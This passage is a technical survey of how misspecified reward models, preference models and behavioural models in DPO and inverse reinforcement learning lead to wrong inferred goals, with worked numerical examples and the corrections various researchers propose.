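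$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\big|\le\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]}.$$

In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.063. For the policy that always gives the worthless response, the bound is 0.063 × √999 = 2.0, almost exactly the actual error. For a policy that spreads its choices evenly over 100 responses, C is 10 and the error is at most 0.19.

A *pessimistic* policy maximises the average score minus $\gamma\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}$, where γ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square error. Its true reward is at most $2\gamma\sqrt{C(\pi')-1}$ below that of any other policy π′. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) derives a regret bound of this form, which depends on C for the best policy rather than for the learned policy. In the example, choosing uniformly among the 100 truly best responses would give a true reward of 0.95, so the pessimistic policy is guaranteed a true reward of at least 0.57.

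The comparisons also have to cover the differences that matter for the new policy. Pukdee and colleagues measure this coverage with *connectivity*, which is low if two reward models can nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree on the pairs the developer will use them to score. Their error bound divides by connectivity, so low connectivity makes the bound larger. When the family of scores is too small to contain the target, part of the error doesn't shrink with more data, and low connectivity magnifies that part too.

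In one experiment, researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real data sets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which put more emphasis on safety, had low connectivity to the test data and produced reward models that were 74% and 75% accurate. SHP had much higher connectivity and gave 78%, while UltraFeedback's own training data gave 82%. Training a policy changes the responses the reward model has to judge, so a reward model that is accurate on current responses can be less accurate on those of the policy it helps to train.

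The guarantee for a pessimistic policy also depends on γ, which the developer has to estimate. If the family contains the true reward and the comparisons identify it, γ can shrink to zero as data accumulate. Otherwise γ can't go below the error of the closest reward model. Choosing γ is then as difficult as choosing the radius of an ambiguity set. If reviewers never notice a security flaw, their comparisons contain no sign of it, and the developer could easily set γ far too low.

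## Does training a language model directly on preferences avoid the problem?

In two-stage training, the developer fits a reward model to human comparisons and then trains a policy to score highly on it. The policy tends to learn responses that the reward model overrates. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, and needs less computation. But DPO still fits scores to people's choices, and because it computes those scores from the policy, they can be wrong even when human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

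### The reward inside a policy

The second stage of two-stage training looks for the policy π that maximises, for each prompt x,

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy and λ is the penalty for moving away from it. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},$$

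where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\lambda\log Z(x)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, so the best policy is the one closest to π*. DPO's derivation takes the best policy to be π* itself. Solving the definition of π* for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x).$$

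When people compare two responses to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel. DPO therefore puts the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of π* and minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

The step that sets the best policy equal to π* is valid only if the policy class includes every possible distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the policy classes of real language models are far from meeting this condition, because the models have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response.

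They call $\lambda\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the policy's *implicit reward*. With unlimited data, DPO finds the implicit reward that is KL-closest to the true one, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. This is the same projection as in the previous section, except that the only candidates are rewards that the policy class can express. If the true reward isn't among them, DPO is misspecified. (A separate reward model is also a finite network and can be misspecified too, but the developer can make it more flexible without changing the policy.)

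### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues show how much harm this can do with an example of one prompt and three responses. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The starting policy gives each response a third of the time, and training can change only one number, θ:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{(e^{\theta},\ e^{-\theta},\ 1)}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}$$

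Raising θ makes the first response more common and the second less common. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are λθ, −λθ and 0. Each pair of responses requires a different value of λθ:

| Pair | Comparisons | True preference | λθ that would fit this pair | DPO's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First over third | 50 | 73% | 1 | 60% |
| Second over third | 5 | 88% | −2 | 40% |
| Second over first | 5 | 73% | −0.5 | 31% |

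DPO has to compromise, and the first pair dominates the data. The minimum of the expected loss is at λθ = 0.40, where the model gets the direction of both other pairs wrong. With λ = 1, the resulting policies are as follows:

| | θ | First response | Second (best) | Third | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, counts as above | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 1.90 |
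| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| AuxDPO (explained below) | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Two-stage training with the true reward | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |
| π*, which the class can't express | – | 24% | 67% | 9% | 2.58 |

DPO makes the best response the least common, and the trained policy gets less reward than the policy it started from. More data in the same proportions would lead to the same policy. The result depends on the mix of pairs compared. If every other pair is compared 5 times, DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction once the first and third responses are compared more than 18 times.

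### Why two-stage training behaves differently

A separate reward model with three free scores would learn the rewards in this example exactly, whatever the counts. The second stage then can't lower the average reward. The starting policy has zero penalty, so the trained policy's average reward minus its penalty must be at least the starting policy's average reward. Because the penalty is never negative, the trained policy's average reward must be at least that high too.

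When λ is large, the policy stays close to its starting point, and Gopalan and colleagues derive a formula for the policy that two-stage training produces. The formula amounts to a least-squares fit of implicit rewards to the true rewards, with each response weighted by how often the starting policy produces it. In the example, the true rewards minus their average are 0, 1 and −1, and the best fit of the form (λθ, −λθ, 0) has λθ = −0.5. Near the starting policy, both methods therefore project the same reward onto the same family, but DPO's weights depend on how the data were collected, while those in two-stage training depend on the starting policy.

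This comparison favours two-stage training because Gopalan and colleagues assume that the first stage learns the true reward, which it won't do when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. A limited policy class also affects the second stage. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the best policy within a class may differ greatly from the unrestricted optimum. In the example, π* gives the first response more often than the third, while the policy from two-stage training gives the third more often.

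### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction that keeps DPO's single stage. *AuxDPO* adds an adjustable offset δ(x, y) to the implicit reward of each response in the data and trains the offsets together with the policy. Without a restriction, the offsets could explain all the comparisons and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0,$$

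with the gradient taken at the starting policy. These are the changes to the reward that wouldn't affect the result of two-stage training, as long as the policy stays near its starting point.

In the example, the restriction forces the first two responses to have the same offset. The offsets can fit the 50 comparisons by raising both responses relative to the third, but only θ can change the difference between the first two. That difference is 2λθ and its true value is −1, so direct training fits all three pairs exactly when λθ = −0.5. At λ = 1, it moves θ half as far as two-stage training would. At λ = 10, the two methods nearly agree, with θ at −0.050 for direct training and −0.053 for two-stage training.

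Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B either on part of MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, or on UltraFeedback, then measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro. IPO and DPOP are variants of DPO.

| | Trained on MMLU-Pro | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| DPOP | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

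AuxDPO gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one more often than DPO did in all twelve combinations of three models, two tests and both kinds of training data, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one. For the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the eight processors, compared with about 29 GiB for DPO.

It isn't clear that the improvement comes from the mechanism in the theory. A large language model has many more parameters than there are responses in the data, so applying the restriction to those responses alone would usually force every offset to zero and turn AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models, the implementation therefore only penalises violations, batch by batch, and keeps the offsets away from zero. Such offsets might also help by absorbing mislabelled comparisons. However, Gopalan and colleagues report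 that AuxDPO was significantly better than DPO when they trained only a small part of the network, as one would expect if the policy class were the problem.

### Guarding against different comparisons

Another group of remedies applies distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to DPO. They minimise the worst average DPO loss over an ambiguity set around the observed comparisons, as the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The versions differ mainly in what the adversary may change:

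- *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets it change the whole distribution of comparisons, within a Wasserstein or KL ball.
- *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) aims at changes in the prompts, within a total variation distance.
- *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) targets only the preference labels. Its argument is that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses, but is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about what people prefer.
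- *TPO* (2026) covers the proportions of different groups, the prompts within each group and the preferences, but keeps the pairs of responses fixed.

Whether this caution helps depends on why the labels disagree, as in the hospital example. If 10% of the labels favour B over A, ordinary DPO with a flexible policy learns a 90% preference for A, while the robust version with a KL ball of radius 0.1 learns 74%. The weaker preference is reasonable if the model's future users may be more divided than the labellers, but not if everybody prefers A and the labels favouring B are mistakes.

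An earlier method, Dr. DPO, is also meant to handle such mistakes. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced it as one extra line of code and reported better results than DPO in controlling the sentiment of generated text and in single-turn dialogue, with and without label noise.

None of these ambiguity sets fixes a policy class that is too narrow. At the starting policy, θ = 0, the implicit rewards are all zero, so every comparison has a loss of log 2 and the adversary can't raise the average. In the three-response example, the ordinary average loss is convex in θ with its minimum at 0.40, so it exceeds log 2 for every negative θ. The worst-case loss is at least as high for any ambiguity set that includes the training data, so the robust choice of θ can't be negative. Since the right direction is negative, robust training can at best leave the policy where it started.

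*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further limits of robust DPO: preference labels can be systematically wrong, caution can reduce average utility, and the method protects only against shifts included in its ambiguity set.

### Leaving the link open

The *link* is the function that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that it is logistic. Suppose instead that people choose at random 40% of the time and follow the logistic curve otherwise. On one prompt, the better response leads by 1 in reward, and people choose it 64% of the time. On another, the better response leads by 4, and people choose it 79% of the time. DPO would infer leads of 0.57 and 1.32, a ratio of 2.3 instead of 4. The trained policy then changes too much on the first prompt relative to the second.

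Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that the link is some unknown increasing function. Rewards can still be learned from comparisons among three responses. If people prefer A to B exactly as often as B to C, the reward gap between A and B must equal the gap between B and C under any such link, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. Enough comparisons of this kind determine the rewards up to their scale and a constant for each prompt. The scale doesn't matter, because the developer separately sets how far the policy may move from its starting point.

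Kallus develops three methods. The first, PSPO, finds the best-fitting increasing link for each candidate policy and chooses the policy with the best overall fit. The second, OSPO, estimates the link by regressing people's choices on the difference in implicit rewards. The third, RSPO, avoids estimating the link by asking whether the policy ranks the comparisons correctly. In practice it minimises

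$$\sum_{i,j}\log\big(1+e^{-s_i-s_j}\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the preferred response's lead in implicit reward in comparison i. DPO minimises the sum of $\log(1+e^{-s_i})$, which treats each comparison separately.

In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well when the link was logistic. As Kallus moved the link away from the logistic shape, DPO got worse, while OSPO remained the best. PSPO was less accurate but nearly unaffected by the change. RSPO tolerated small departures but also got worse with large ones, because this practical version still uses a logistic loss. A small experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, which used an existing reward model as the true reward, showed a similar pattern, except that RSPO was the most stable of the three. Kallus advises reading that experiment only qualitatively, since it had four repetitions.

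These methods guard against a wrong link function, but they still assume that a single reward lies behind all the choices. No single reward can produce the previous section's 70% cycle, because all three reward differences would have to be positive, and differences around a cycle must sum to zero.

The guarantees also assume that the policy class contains the best policy. Kallus explains that if it doesn't, each method should be expected to settle on its own best approximation, which may fit the preferences well and still give a poor policy. In the three-response example, the best increasing link gives a total log loss over the 60 comparisons of 39.2 for a positive θ and 41.0 for a negative θ. PSPO would therefore make the same mistake as DPO and favour the first response.

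### Two chances to be right

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by estimating how good a policy is instead of fitting its implicit reward. It measures a policy by its *total preference*, the probability that people prefer its response to one from the starting policy. One way to estimate this is with a preference model $\hat g(y,y')$, which predicts the chance that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, but the estimate is wrong if the model is wrong. Another is to reweight the observed choices by how much more often the new policy gives each response than the starting policy does, which gives a wrong estimate if the developer misjudges those frequencies for the starting policy.

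The doubly robust estimate combines the two. For a comparison of $Y_1$ with $Y_2$, let Z be 1 if the person preferred $Y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the prompt, the estimate is the average over the data of

$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,Y_a)\big]+\frac12\left(\frac{\pi(Y_1)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_1)}-\frac{\pi(Y_2)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_2)}\right)\big(Z-\hat g(Y_1,Y_2)\big).$$

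The second term corrects the preference model by its own errors on the observed choices. Suppose the starting policy gives A and B equally often, people prefer A to B 80% of the time, and the new policy always gives A. Its true total preference is 65%, the average of 50% against A and 80% against B. If the preference model is useless and always predicts 50%, the first term is 50%. The second term averages 15 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 65% on average. If the preference model is correct, its errors average zero, so a mistake about the starting policy does not bias the estimate. If both are wrong, some error usually remains. For example, with the useless preference model and the false belief that the starting policy gives A 80% of the time, the estimate averages 59%.

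Xu and colleagues tested this on film reviews, where the true total preference was 68.1%. When both components were wrong, the error was much larger than when at least one was correct, and it hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons.

Their training method, DRPO, maximises the estimate minus the usual KL penalty. They bound how far the trained policy's total preference falls below that of the best policy in its class. Apart from sampling error and the penalty, the bound depends on the product of the errors in the two components, so two errors of 0.1 contribute on the order of 0.01. It doesn't require the class to contain π* or the preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the three-response example, the responses beat a random response from the starting policy 50%, 70% and 30% of the time, so with an accurate preference model DRPO moves towards the second response, as it should. The correction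 term assumes independent draws from the starting policy, which data dominated by one pair can't be, so the preference model has to be accurate in this example.

In a test on summarising Reddit posts, where the assumed starting policy was wrong, a GPT-4o judge preferred DRPO's summaries to Dr. DPO's 72.5% of the time. DRPO's win rates against six other variants of DPO ranged from 57.5% to 98.5%. The results were less clear on a dialogue data set that probably contains noisy labels. With a Bradley–Terry preference model, DRPO won 57% of comparisons with standard two-stage training but did only about as well as DPO. With a more general preference model, it did best on prompts like those in training. On a broader set of instructions, it did about as well as the variants of DPO designed for noisy labels.

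DRPO therefore protects against a wrong model of preferences if the developer knows the starting policy. That is realistic when the responses come from the developer's own model, but less so when they come from a mixture of other people's models. Total preference has the same weakness as Borda count, because it ignores how strongly people care. A college-advice chatbot that maximised total preference would leave out the information about grants, even with a perfect preference model.

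## How wrong can inferred goals be when the model of human choice is wrong?

People give comparisons on request, but their ordinary behaviour, such as the routes they drive and the jobs they take, is also evidence of what they want. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from this behaviour. It requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's goals produce her choices. If that assumption is wrong, IRL may predict her behaviour very well and still infer the wrong goals.

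In the usual setting, a person in state s takes an action a, which leads to a next state s′ with some probability and brings a reward R(s, a, s′). A reward t steps away counts for only $\gamma^t$ as much as one now, where γ, the discount rate, is below 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Write Q*(s, a) for the total discounted reward the person can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Most IRL methods use one of three behavioural models:

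- *Optimality*: she takes only actions with the highest Q*.
- *Boltzmann rationality*: she takes action a with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, so better actions are more likely, and a higher β makes her more consistent.
- *Maximum causal entropy*: her policy maximises the expected discounted sum of R + αH, where H is the entropy of her choice in each state. She trades some reward for keeping her choices random.

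For a single choice between two options, Boltzmann rationality is the Bradley–Terry model with every score multiplied by β, and maximum causal entropy is the same model with β = 1/α. The two models of choice can differ when there are several steps. Suppose door A leads to one dish worth 1, and door B to ten dishes worth 0.9 each (ignoring discounting). A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A 52% of the time. Under maximum causal entropy with α = 1, having ten dishes to choose from adds log 10 = 2.30 to the value of B, so she picks B 90% of the time. A learner based on Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would estimate from her choices that B is worth 2.2 more than A, when it is worth 0.1 less.

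### A procrastinator's goals

Steinhardt and Evans described the danger in a 2017 essay, *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning*. In their main example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Many people put off things they care about in this way. One explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which, for example, the value of something d days away is proportional to 1/(1 + d).

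Suppose doing a task lowers Alice's utility by 1 and brings a reward of 2.5 the next day. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits. She faces the same choice each day and keeps waiting until day nine, when she can't put it off any longer. She then works because 0.25 is better than nothing. An optimal person who valued the task at more than 1 would do it on the first day, since finishing late carries a small penalty. A learner that assumes Alice is optimal therefore infers after one day that the task is worth less than 1 to her.

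Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner that also allowed for random mistakes. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finished on day nine, that probability jumped back to roughly its starting value, because the learner now attributed the whole sequence to chance. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

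A wrong goal can even predict behaviour better than the right one. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. The hypothesis that she enjoys the task predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. If it assigns a 99% probability to her doing the task each day, its average log loss is 0.056. A hypothesis with the right goal does better only if it typically assigns her actual behaviour a probability above about 95%. If it is slightly wrong about how she plans, it may fall below that threshold, and the KL-closest model then has the wrong goal.

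A learner can also infer the wrong goal when it is mistaken about what a person knows. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed probably wanted a drink, but a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours would infer that she wanted a walk.

### Errors that leave the goal intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a behavioural model are harmless. They assume that the learner has enough data to know the person's policy exactly. The person produces that policy from her true reward R* by some process g, while the learner assumes a process f. The learner settles on a reward $R_h$ that would explain the policy if f were right:

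$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)$$

The model f is robust to the error if $R_h$ is equivalent to R* for every possible R*. Skalse and Abate consider two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other:

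- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state;
- *S′-redistribution*, which changes the rewards for an action's possible results without changing their average.

Their main results for the standard models are as follows:

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
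|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann rationality | a wrong β | any behaviour that sometimes uses every action and uses the best ones most |
| Maximum causal entropy | a wrong α | no simple description |

As with comparisons, a wrong β just rescales the inferred reward, but only if the person's β is the same in every state. Suppose one meal is worth 1 more than another to a person, and one medicine is worth 2 more than another. She judges meals well (β = 4) and medicines less well (β = 1). A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers that the better meal is worth 4 more and the better medicine 2 more. It still picks the best meal and the best medicine, which matches the right-hand column. But if it can get only one of them right, it wrongly chooses the meal.

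### Why a wrong discount rate is different

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or to wrong *dynamics* (the probabilities with which actions lead to new states). In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even an almost correct discount rate does not guarantee almost correct policies. In 2022 they had presumed that it would still give almost correct policies.

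Suppose a new job pays a bonus of 99 on the first day and costs 1 in stress on every later day. At γ = 0.99 per day, the stress adds up to 0.99/0.01 = 99, so the job is worth nothing overall. At γ = 0.98, it adds up to only 49, so the job is worth 50. A person who discounts at 0.98 is therefore eager to take it. A learner that assumes 0.99 infers from her eagerness that the job is worth 50 at that rate, although her true reward makes it worth 0. If the bonus and the stress were both 1,000 times larger, the error would be 50,000. Moving the two discount rates closer together doesn't limit the error, because larger amounts can always make up for it. (The bonus and the stress together are an instance of potential shaping at γ = 0.99, with Φ = 100 in the job and 0 outside it.)

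A wrong model of the dynamics has the same effect. A gamble that wins or loses 1,000 with equal probability has an expected value of 0, but if the chance of winning is 51%, the expected value is 20. If a person knows the chance is 51% and takes the gamble eagerly, a learner that assumes even chances must infer that she likes gambling. The error again grows with the stakes.

Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount rate is wrong at all, and actions have any effect on what happens next, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. The same holds if the assumed dynamics are wrong. The worst case is therefore roughly as bad as picking a reward at random. This result holds whether one judges the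 inferred reward by the person's discount rate, the learner's or some other, and it covers nearly any behavioural model with ordinary exponential discounting.

They also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 prefers A to B by 0.001, so she chooses A 50.025% of the time. If the learner estimates this rate as 49.975%, it infers that she prefers B by 0.001. The distance between the two rewards is then 1, the largest possible. But this distance ignores the strength of her preference, and she would lose only 0.001 each time the learner chose B for her.

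### A more hopeful result

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) fit a reward parameter θ by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one.

They first construct a case in which the inference fails. Suppose a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and her reward is $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, which favours high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if θ is near 0. The learner assumes she is Boltzmann rational. Her true θ is near 0, but she overrates a tiny interval just below 1, where the density of her choices is about a billion times what the learner's model predicts for that θ. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the KL divergence between her actual choice distribution and the predicted one is only about 0.01. Yet if the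 learner sees only one choice and it falls in that interval, it concludes that θ is near 1.

Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a person for any assumed model and any record of continuous actions, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They require the recorded action to be the person's most likely one. This makes the example sound less contrived than it is, because the action is most likely only in the sense that the density is highest there. She would pick a number in the interval about once in 1,700 choices, and in a long record her other choices would show that θ is near 0. The failure therefore requires both a peculiar person and an unrepresentative record.

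Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, curves downwards by at least some fixed amount c. They assume this of both the person and the model, but with unlimited data it is enough to assume it of the model. Let F(θ) be the KL divergence from the person's policy to the model's policy at θ, averaged over the states she visits. The estimate $\tilde\theta$ minimises F, and F curves upwards by at least c, so

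$$\frac{c}{2}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le F(\theta^*)-F(\tilde\theta)\le F(\theta^*).$$

The squared error in the reward is therefore at most 2/c times F(θ*), the error in the behavioural model at the true reward. Halving the error in the model halves this bound.

The curvature condition can fail for quite natural behaviour. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid where going up is optimal if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could have a θ in either range, and a small error in the model may determine which range the learner picks.

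Even when the condition holds, c can be tiny. Suppose a person follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, except that she chooses at random 2% of the time. When one option is worth 10 more than the other, she picks the worse one about 1% of the time, so a learner that doesn't account for the random choices infers a difference of 4.6. The KL divergence is only 0.04. As in the previous section's example, large differences shrink more than small ones. Here a tiny error in the model causes a large error in the inferred difference because her choices are nearly certain.

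For a wrong discount rate, Hong and colleagues limit the error in the behavioural model to

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where |A| is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and γ* are the assumed and true rates. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500, which is far too large to be useful. The formula shows that the error disappears as the rates approach each other, but doesn't show that it is small.

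Their experiments are more encouraging. In three small gridworlds, simulated people headed for a goal worth 3. They could also stop at a nearer place worth 1, and each step had a 30% chance of taking them in an unintended direction. Some underestimated this chance, and others discounted the future too steeply. The learner had to infer the value of the goal, which could be anything from 1 to 4. The error in the inferred value grew with the error in the behavioural model, but less than proportionally. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the learner inferred the position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations.

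Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, and gave the learner a series of behavioural models that mixed this imitation with near-optimal play in different proportions. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position, with no sudden jumps. But each change in the mix moved the model directly towards the right one. Researchers who don't know the right model can't be sure their changes will do that, and might correct one bias that had been offsetting another.

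### How both results can be true

Skalse and Abate find that even a tiny error in the discount rate can ruin the inferred reward, while Hong and colleagues find that the damage shrinks with the error. They reach different conclusions mainly because they allow different sets of rewards. Suppose the learner in the job example knows that the daily stress can't exceed 1. If the true rate is 0.9899 and the assumed rate is 0.99, the job seems worth about 1 instead of 0. This error in the job's value shrinks as the assumed rate approaches the true one. Without a limit on the stress, it can be arbitrarily large. In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, only one number was unknown, so the reward could not combine large benefits and penalties that nearly cancel.

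Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best. As Skalse and Abate point out, this is false in most real cases, since potential shaping alone produces infinitely many rewards that explain the same behaviour. They also object to measuring error by the squared distance between reward parameters. Doubling a reward changes its parameters but not its ranking of policies. A tiny reward and its negative have almost the same parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. In the example with A and B, the squared distance between the two rewards is only 0.000004.

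Skalse and Abate concede that they analyse the worst case, in which a single pair of rewards is enough to show that a model isn't robust. Restricting the possible rewards can remove those pairs. For example, if only one transition between states carries any reward, a wrong discount rate does no harm, because the rate no longer affects which policies are optimal. A developer who knows something about what people can plausibly want may therefore get useful answers from an imperfect behavioural model. But if the restriction excludes the person's true reward, the set of possible rewards is wrong as well as the behavioural model.

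### Assuming the wrong options

A behavioural model also includes an assumption about what the person could have done instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger one. Suppose a robot initially considers it equally likely that she values the cheap pack 2 units more than the flashy one or the reverse, and assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If it thinks she saw both packs, one purchase raises its belief that she prefers the flashy pack to 88%, and five purchases raise it to over 99.99%. If it knows she saw only the flashy pack, its belief stays at 50% however many times she buys it.

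Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of error, with 24 cases of each, in small gridworlds where a person demonstrated a route and the robot inferred her reward. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

| Options the robot assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | yes | 0.04 |
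| Too many | yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | no | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | no | 2.06 |

Freedman and colleagues explain why the regrets in the first two averages cancel. If the person would choose the same option from either set, swapping the robot's set with the person's set reverses the sign of the regret. The average regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely, though a particular error can still cause large regret.

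The errors in the last row were by far the worst, with a regret of 24.7 in one case, although the median was zero for every kind of error. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad routes through lava, and took the slightly less bad one. The robot's model of her options left out the other bad route and included several better ones that she couldn't take. Her route was the worst in that model, so the robot inferred that she wanted long routes with plenty of lava, when she actually wanted the opposite.

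A more natural bias also made the robot do worse, with a regret of 0.67. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot interpreted her choice as if she had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. But in the peanut example, assuming too many options misled the robot. A robot can be sure that its set of options is wrong only when a person does something outside that set. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on some safe default behaviour.

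### Learning how people choose

Since no simple model of human choice is right, an alternative is to learn the behavioural model from data along with the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and co-authors tried this in 2019 and met significant practical difficulties. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 proof that a learner cannot reliably separate goals from biases if it infers both from the same behaviour and prefers the simplest combined explanation. For instance, someone who always does what is best by a reward R behaves exactly like someone who always does what is worst by −R. The learner therefore needs some other information about how people choose.

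Fitting a flexible model of human learning can also make people appear to have biases they don't have. Psychologists often fit Q-learning models to people's repeated choices between two options with uncertain payoffs. In these models, a person moves her estimate of an option's value part of the way towards each new outcome. The fits suggest that people learn more from good news and from outcomes that confirm their choices. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted the same model to a simulated Bayesian learner, which has neither bias, and the fit showed both.

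A Bayesian's estimates move less as evidence accumulates. With a flat prior on a coin's chance of heads, the estimate moves a third of the way towards the first outcome and only a twelfth of the way towards the tenth. A model with constant learning rates can't represent this slowdown, so fitting one to a Bayesian's choices may produce different learning rates for good and bad news. An IRL system that corrected for this supposed bias would misinterpret the choices of people who didn't have it.

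*More Than Irrational* (2025) takes a more specific approach, attributing irrational behaviour to imperfect memory and inferring the details from what a person does. This would suit someone who keeps resetting a forgotten password, since an ordinary IRL system might infer that they want to reset passwords. But the method assumes that both the person and the learner know the dynamics of the environment, which is one of the assumptions that Skalse and Abate found most dangerous to get wrong. The paper also describes its memory model as probably too simple for real people.

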